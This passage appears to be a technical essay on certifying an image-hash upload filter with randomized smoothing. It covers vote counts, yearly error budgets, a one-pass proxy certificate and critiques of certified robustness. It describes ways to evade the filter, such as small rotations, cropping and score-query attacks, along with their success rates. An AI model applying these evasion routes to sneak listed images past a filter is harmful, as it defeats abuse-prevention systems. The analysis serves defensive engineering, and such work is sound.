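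Noise is added to both images, but the attacker can change only the upload. The total change to the pair therefore equals the change to the upload, so the full radius applies to the upload. As with CERTIFY, the guarantee is pointwise and requires fresh noise.

The second part of DualShield hardens a picture before its owner publishes it, changing each colour value by up to 16 brightness steps so that later copies match more firmly. With hardening, DualShield certified all 300 genuine pairs at a radius of 0.2 for each of the eight hashes. The illustrative filter cannot use hardening because attackers already have the unhardened originals of pictures in circulation, so the relevant results here are those for smoothing alone.

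| Hash | Mean certified radius | Genuine pairs certified as matches at 0.2 | Unrelated pairs that matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralHash | 0.169 | 51.3% | 0% |
| DINOHash | 0.269 | 88.7% | 0% |
| HybridHash | 0.277 | 92.7% | 0.05% |
| SSCD | 0.215 | 69.0% | 0% |
| SimDINO | 0.218 | 69.0% | 0% |
| ViT2Hash | 0.266 | 86.3% | 0.10% |
| C-PDNA | 0.299 | 100% | 6.05% |
| C-PDQ | 0.299 | 100% | 100% |

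The highest radius in the table, 0.299, is the most that 5,000 unanimous votes can certify at these settings. The hardened hashes also average 0.299, so the paper's headline radius of about 0.3 reflects the number of votes more than the strength of the hashes.

An operator can't choose a hash by its certificates alone. C-PDQ matched every unrelated pair in this configuration, so its match decisions are perfectly stable but useless. DINOHash is a better choice for the example because it has the highest certified share among the hashes with no false matches.

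Even for DINOHash, the evidence on false matches is thin. It produced no matches in 2,000 unrelated pairs, which is compatible with a false-match rate of up to about 0.15% per pair, at 95% confidence. The pairs came from only 100 images, so they are not independent and the true uncertainty is larger. With 1,000 references on the list, a rate of 0.15% would give an honest upload 1.5 false matches on average. To show that a list of this length stops fewer than 1% of honest uploads, the operator would need to test about 300,000 independent unrelated pairs and find no match.

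### When the filter may publish

The radii in the table concern matches. They say how far someone can alter a copy before the smoothed matcher might stop recognising it. The costly mistake for the filter is to publish a listed picture, though, so the certificate that matters on arrival is one for a non-match. The same procedure can issue it. The operator adopts this rule with r = 0.2:

- If every comparison with the list gives a certified non-match at a radius above 0.2, publish the upload.
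- If a comparison gives a certified match, block it.
- In all other cases, hold it for a person to review.

Suppose an attacker starts from a copy that the smoothed matcher recognises and alters it by at most 0.2. If the filter certifies the altered upload as a non-match at a radius above 0.2, the certificate also applies to the unaltered copy. The smoothed matcher recognises that copy, so the certificate is false. Fresh noise keeps the chance of such a false certificate at α or less.

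A longer list does not increase this chance. An upload is published only if it is certified as a non-match against every reference, so an altered copy of a listed picture has to get a false certificate in the comparison with that picture. The budget therefore counts uploads, regardless of the list's length.

A recognised copy whose match radius is below 0.2 is still safe under this rule. A small alteration may turn the match into an abstention, but the upload then goes to a reviewer. The match radii therefore determine how much work an attacker can create for reviewers, while α limits automatic publication.

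The operator needs to know how often ordinary uploads get a certified non-match at 0.2, but DualShield's tests leave this out. If 1% of ordinary uploads did not get one, the service would hold 100,000 uploads a day. Reviewing them at 30 seconds each would take about 830 hours of work daily.

With noise on both images, a list of 1,000 references would require more than five million noisy copies of references for each upload. To avoid this, the operator can add noise only to the upload and compare each noisy copy with all the stored hashes. The smoothing proof gives the same radius formula, but the vote shares may differ from those in the table, so the operator would have to measure them again. A quick search that first picks out the likely references would also save time, but the attacker could evade that search, and the certificate would not cover it.

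### The budget for a year

At the published α of 0.001, ten uploads use up a 1% budget. The operator instead sets α = δ/Q, as before, and must decide whose uploads to count in Q.

If the service can limit an attacker to 10,000 uploads a year, α is 10⁻⁶, but this claim covers only one attacker. A hundred attackers who each used their full allowance would bring the sum of the bounds to 100%, and so would one attacker with a hundred unlinked accounts. Counting all 3.65 billion uploads avoids both problems because it doesn't matter who sent them. α is then about 2.7 × 10⁻¹².

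| Uploads in the budget | α for δ = 1% | Unanimous votes that certify 0.299 | Largest radius with 5,000 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10⁻³ | 5,000 | 0.299 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 10,000 | 0.278 |
| 3.65 billion | 2.7 × 10⁻¹² | 19,300 | 0.256 |

Budgeting for all the traffic requires about 3.9 times as many votes as the published setting, and less than twice as many as budgeting for a single attacker with 10,000 uploads. Allowing for tenfold growth would add another 9%.

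The filter doesn't need the extra votes, because 0.256 is still above the 0.2 it relies on. With 5,000 votes at α = 0.001, an upload can have about 82 dissenting votes and still get a certificate at 0.2. At α = 2.7 × 10⁻¹², it can have about 48. The stricter setting therefore affects only uploads with between 49 and 82 dissenting votes, which go to a reviewer instead of being published directly.

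The number of votes affects the amount of computation much more than the strictness of α does. Checking ten million uploads a day, with 5,100 noisy copies of each, requires about 590,000 hashes a second. *Double Down on Defense* lists the amount of computation smoothing requires as a problem for future work.

The operator could greatly reduce this computation by certifying the references in advance, which a classifier of arbitrary photographs cannot do. Suppose a certificate shows that exact copies of a listed picture match out to a radius of 0.299. Any alteration of that picture by at most 0.2 then keeps at least 84% of the votes for a match. A plain majority of 100 votes would miss the altered copy with a probability below 10⁻¹⁴, or less than 0.004% over the whole year's uploads. This leaves almost all of δ for the one-off certificates for the references. The method does not cover references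 with smaller radii, or alterations of a cropped copy unless the operator adds that copy to the list and certifies it too.

Either way, the operator can account for the risk of false certificates across the entire service without knowing which accounts belong together. Upload limits are still useful against attempts that no certificate covers.

### Alterations larger than the radius

A colour image of 512 × 512 pixels, the size used in these tests, has 786,432 colour values. An ℓ₂ distance of 0.2 allows a change of 51 brightness steps in one value, or one step in about 2,600 values (a third of a percent of them). Changing every value by one step gives a distance of 3.5. Saving the picture again at a slightly lower quality will usually change it by more than the certificate covers.

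The weakest adversarial attacks in *Double Down on Defense* had a distance of 40, which is 200 times the limit in the claim and equivalent to changing every colour value by about 11 or 12 brightness steps. The results below are for DINOHash with smoothing alone, at this distance and under the mildest ordinary edits.

| Attempt | Copies that evaded matching |
|---|---|
| Attack with full knowledge of the hash | 23.3% |
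| Attack that sees only the matching score | 3.0% |
| Cropping | 9.5% |
| Rotation | 12.2% |

The mildest rotation tested was 2 degrees. If the published miss rate applied independently to each picture, someone who rotated ten listed pictures by that amount would have about a 73% chance of getting at least one past the matcher. The attack requires only ten uploads and no knowledge of the model. The original DINOHash missed only 2%, so smoothing made rotation more effective.

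The attack results could also understate the danger. The description of the full-knowledge attack doesn't mention averaging over the random noise, the usual way to attack a smoothed model. The tests leave a wide gap between the certified distances and 40.

An upload limit does little against an attacker who can prepare pictures offline with a copy of the hash, but it does more against one who has to learn from the service. The attack that saw only the matching score used up to 1,500 queries per picture, so 10,000 uploads allow at least six complete runs. At a 3% success rate, six runs have a 17% chance of at least one success. With SSCD, where the attack's success rate was 43.7%, the chance is 97%. A limit of 1,000 uploads would not allow even one complete run, if the operator could link the attacker's accounts. The operator should also keep the matching score secret, since this attack depends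 on it.

### A certificate from one forward pass

With 10 million uploads a day, a cheaper certificate is tempting. Zargarbashi and colleagues replace the 1,950 model runs that certify one image in their smoothing setup with a single run. Their proxy certificate works for image classifiers as follows:

1. Collect a few hundred unlabelled images that represent the clean inputs the service will receive.
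2. Run the full smoothing certificate on each of them and note which ones it refuses.
3. Add noise to each image once and record the score the model gives to the predicted class.
4. Set a threshold on this score so that images refused by the full certificate rarely pass. For a radius of 0.14 with σ = 0.5, a 5% tolerance for altered inputs requires a rate of about 2.7% on clean ones.
5. In service, add fresh noise to each input once and certify the prediction if its score is above the threshold.

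Finding the predicted class still takes a vote over 50 noisy copies, so the total is 51 runs instead of 2,000. On ImageNet with a standard network, the proxy kept much of the coverage at small radii, but coverage dropped quickly at larger ones.

| Radius | Certified by full smoothing | Certified by the proxy | Proxy certified and correct | Measured false approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 70.1% | 56.1% | 48.5% | 2.3% |
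| 0.25 | 64.9% | 46.3% | 41.7% | 1.3% |
| 0.50 | 54.7% | 29.0% | 28.0% | 0.3% |

At 0.75, the proxy could not certify anything within its 5% tolerance, while full smoothing still certified 45.5%.

The 5% limit applies to false approvals, in which the proxy certifies a prediction even though an alteration has changed it. This guarantee is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over clean images from the same distribution as the calibration set. An attacker who chooses which pictures to upload can break the assumption that the images come from that distribution.

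Two very different systems could have this average. In one, every image has a 5% chance of a false approval on each submission, so an attacker who submits the same altered image 100 times succeeds with a probability of 99.4%. In the other, one image in twenty fails every time and the rest never fail, so an attacker who finds one of the bad images needs only one submission. The 5% average cannot bound this attacker's chance of success, because it does not limit the failure rate of the image the attacker picks. Using α = 0.05 in the union bound would therefore be a mistake, even when Q = 1.

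On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.12, Zargarbashi and colleagues found that the full certificate rejected about 6% of the images that the proxy approved. The share was about 12% for pictures of cats and deer, 10–11% for images with scores not far above the threshold, and 0.1% for the tenth of images with the highest scores. An attacker who has the model can compute these scores and look for vulnerable images just above the threshold. The full certificate is conservative, so the images it rejects aren't all vulnerable.

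The 5% is also an average over possible calibration sets, so the rate for a particular set can be higher. In one ImageNet test with a larger model, the measured rate was 5.8%.

By the rule given earlier, reducing the tolerance to 2.7 × 10⁻¹² would need at least 365 billion calibration images, and the result would still be an average.

Zargarbashi and colleagues recommend the proxy for applications that can tolerate a bounded error rate, such as auditing large datasets, monitoring robustness, or deciding when an online service should run the compute-intensive certificate. They also mention high-throughput content pipelines. An upload filter is such a pipeline, but a 5% error rate on 10 million daily uploads would mean 500,000 errors a day, so the proxy should not decide what the filter publishes.

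Their two-stage variant does not solve this, because inputs that the proxy approves never reach the full certificate. The filter would need to do the reverse and run the full certificate on every upload it intends to publish. Most uploads are honest, so this would save very little. The proxy could still help the operator track how robust ordinary traffic is from week to week, since an average is enough for that.

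### The complete argument

The operator can now write the claim for the year:

> The service handles at most 3.65 billion uploads in the year. It publishes an upload automatically only after certifying, at a radius above 0.2, that the upload matches no listed picture. The probability that it automatically publishes even one recognised copy altered by at most 0.2 is at most 1% + c.

A copy is recognised if the smoothed matcher matches it to its reference. As in the earlier discussion of common-cause failures, c is the probability of a flaw that affects many certificates at once.

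| Claim | Evidence | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Each upload has a chance of at most 2.7 × 10⁻¹² of a false non-match certificate | The smoothing proof and the Clopper-Pearson bound | The number of votes is fixed in advance, and the hash has no memory of earlier calls |
| The noise is fresh | Design of the generator, and tests of the finished noise | Nobody can predict or reuse the noise; c covers the remaining doubt |
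| Q includes every upload | One counter for all servers, apps and programming interfaces | No route to publication bypasses the counter |
| The service enforces Q | A test showing that automatic publication stops at the limit | Staff cannot raise the limit without a new α |
| An abstention never leads to automatic publication | Tests with a full review queue | Reviewers do not release held uploads unseen |
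| The smoothed matcher recognises the copies that matter | Tests on genuine pairs, including cropped and rotated ones | Copies in circulation resemble the tested ones |

The evidence is stronger for some rows than for others. The claim in the first row follows from a proof if its assumptions hold. Engineers can test the counter and the queue directly. The last row rests on measurements that an attacker can make obsolete. The 1% doesn't depend on those measurements, but the claim's usefulness does, because the claim excludes any copy that the matcher fails to recognise.

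Abstentions need the most careful handling. If staff run the filter again on a held upload, the budget has to include the retry. If the user submits the picture again, it counts as a new upload, which the 3.65 billion already allows for. If a reviewer releases the upload, any mistake is a human error, which the 1% does not cover. An attacker can also fill the review queue with borderline pictures. Limiting held uploads per account slows this, and when the queue is full, the service should delay or refuse uploads.

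Several events would void the claim even if nobody noticed an attack:

- The service publishes held uploads to clear a backlog.
- A software update lets servers share a noise seed.
- Someone adds a faster publication route without the full certificate.
- The operator discovers that rounding errors or a faulty generator distorted the votes.
- Traffic exceeds 3.65 billion and automatic publication continues at the same α.

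Replacing the hash during the year does not belong on this list. The bound holds for each upload with whichever hash is in use at the time, so the operator can keep the count running but would have to restart the tests of recognition and false matches.

For the service as a whole, the operator adds the chance that an uncovered attempt succeeds. With DINOHash, ten slightly rotated pictures are enough to bring that chance to about 73%. The operator therefore could not defend a total of 1% a year for *all* listed pictures, however many votes the service collected.

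### Does the certificate make the service secure?

Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security. Their first reason is that a system can certify an attacked input or a wrong prediction. C-PDQ, which has perfect certificates and declares every pair a match, is a practical example of the constant classifier described earlier.

The upload filter's claim can withstand this objection because the filter does not treat a certificate as a sign that nobody has tampered with an upload. A true non-match certificate at a radius above 0.2 shows only that the upload did not start as a recognised copy and change by 0.2 or less. Cullen and colleagues accept this kind of conditional statement, since they agree that a prediction stays constant when the attacker is known to remain within the certified norm. The table separately lists the claim that the matcher recognises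 the right pictures, which has its own evidence and which C-PDQ would fail. Cullen and colleagues also say that the absence of a certificate may be the only reliable information to act on, and the filter does act on it by holding the upload.

Their point about norms is much harder to answer. They derive what a certificate in one norm guarantees in another. For an attacker who limits the largest change to any colour value, an ℓ₂ radius of 0.2 on an image with 786,432 values guarantees a radius of only 0.2 divided by the square root of 786,432, or about 0.06 of a brightness step. Stored images change in whole steps, so the certificate covers no alteration that changes every value. It does not cover rotation or cropping either. Changing α improves none of this, and the operator has no reason to believe that real attackers stay within 0.2.

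The concern that certificates show attackers where to search matters less here. The filter's operator can keep the radii private. An attacker with a copy of the hash can still calculate them, but the bound of α per upload already accounts for that.

Cullen and colleagues also respond to the argument that a partial improvement is still an improvement. They warn that the word "guarantee" may persuade people that they need no other protection, which would turn the certificate into security theatre. A service that advertised "certified, with a yearly risk of 1%" would prove them right. The operator should say in the same sentence that the 1% applies only to changes too small to see, and that in tests a small rotation hid about one copy in eight.

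With that wording, the strongest argument for the certificate is modest. The certificate settles one part of the risk for every upload, even against attacks nobody has invented yet, so the operator can spend testing time on crops, rotations and larger alterations. At today's radii that part is small, so an operator with a limited budget would gain more from a hash that survives rotation than from 5,000 votes per upload. If later methods certify much larger changes, the same number of uploads and the same α will support a claim that covers attacks people actually make.
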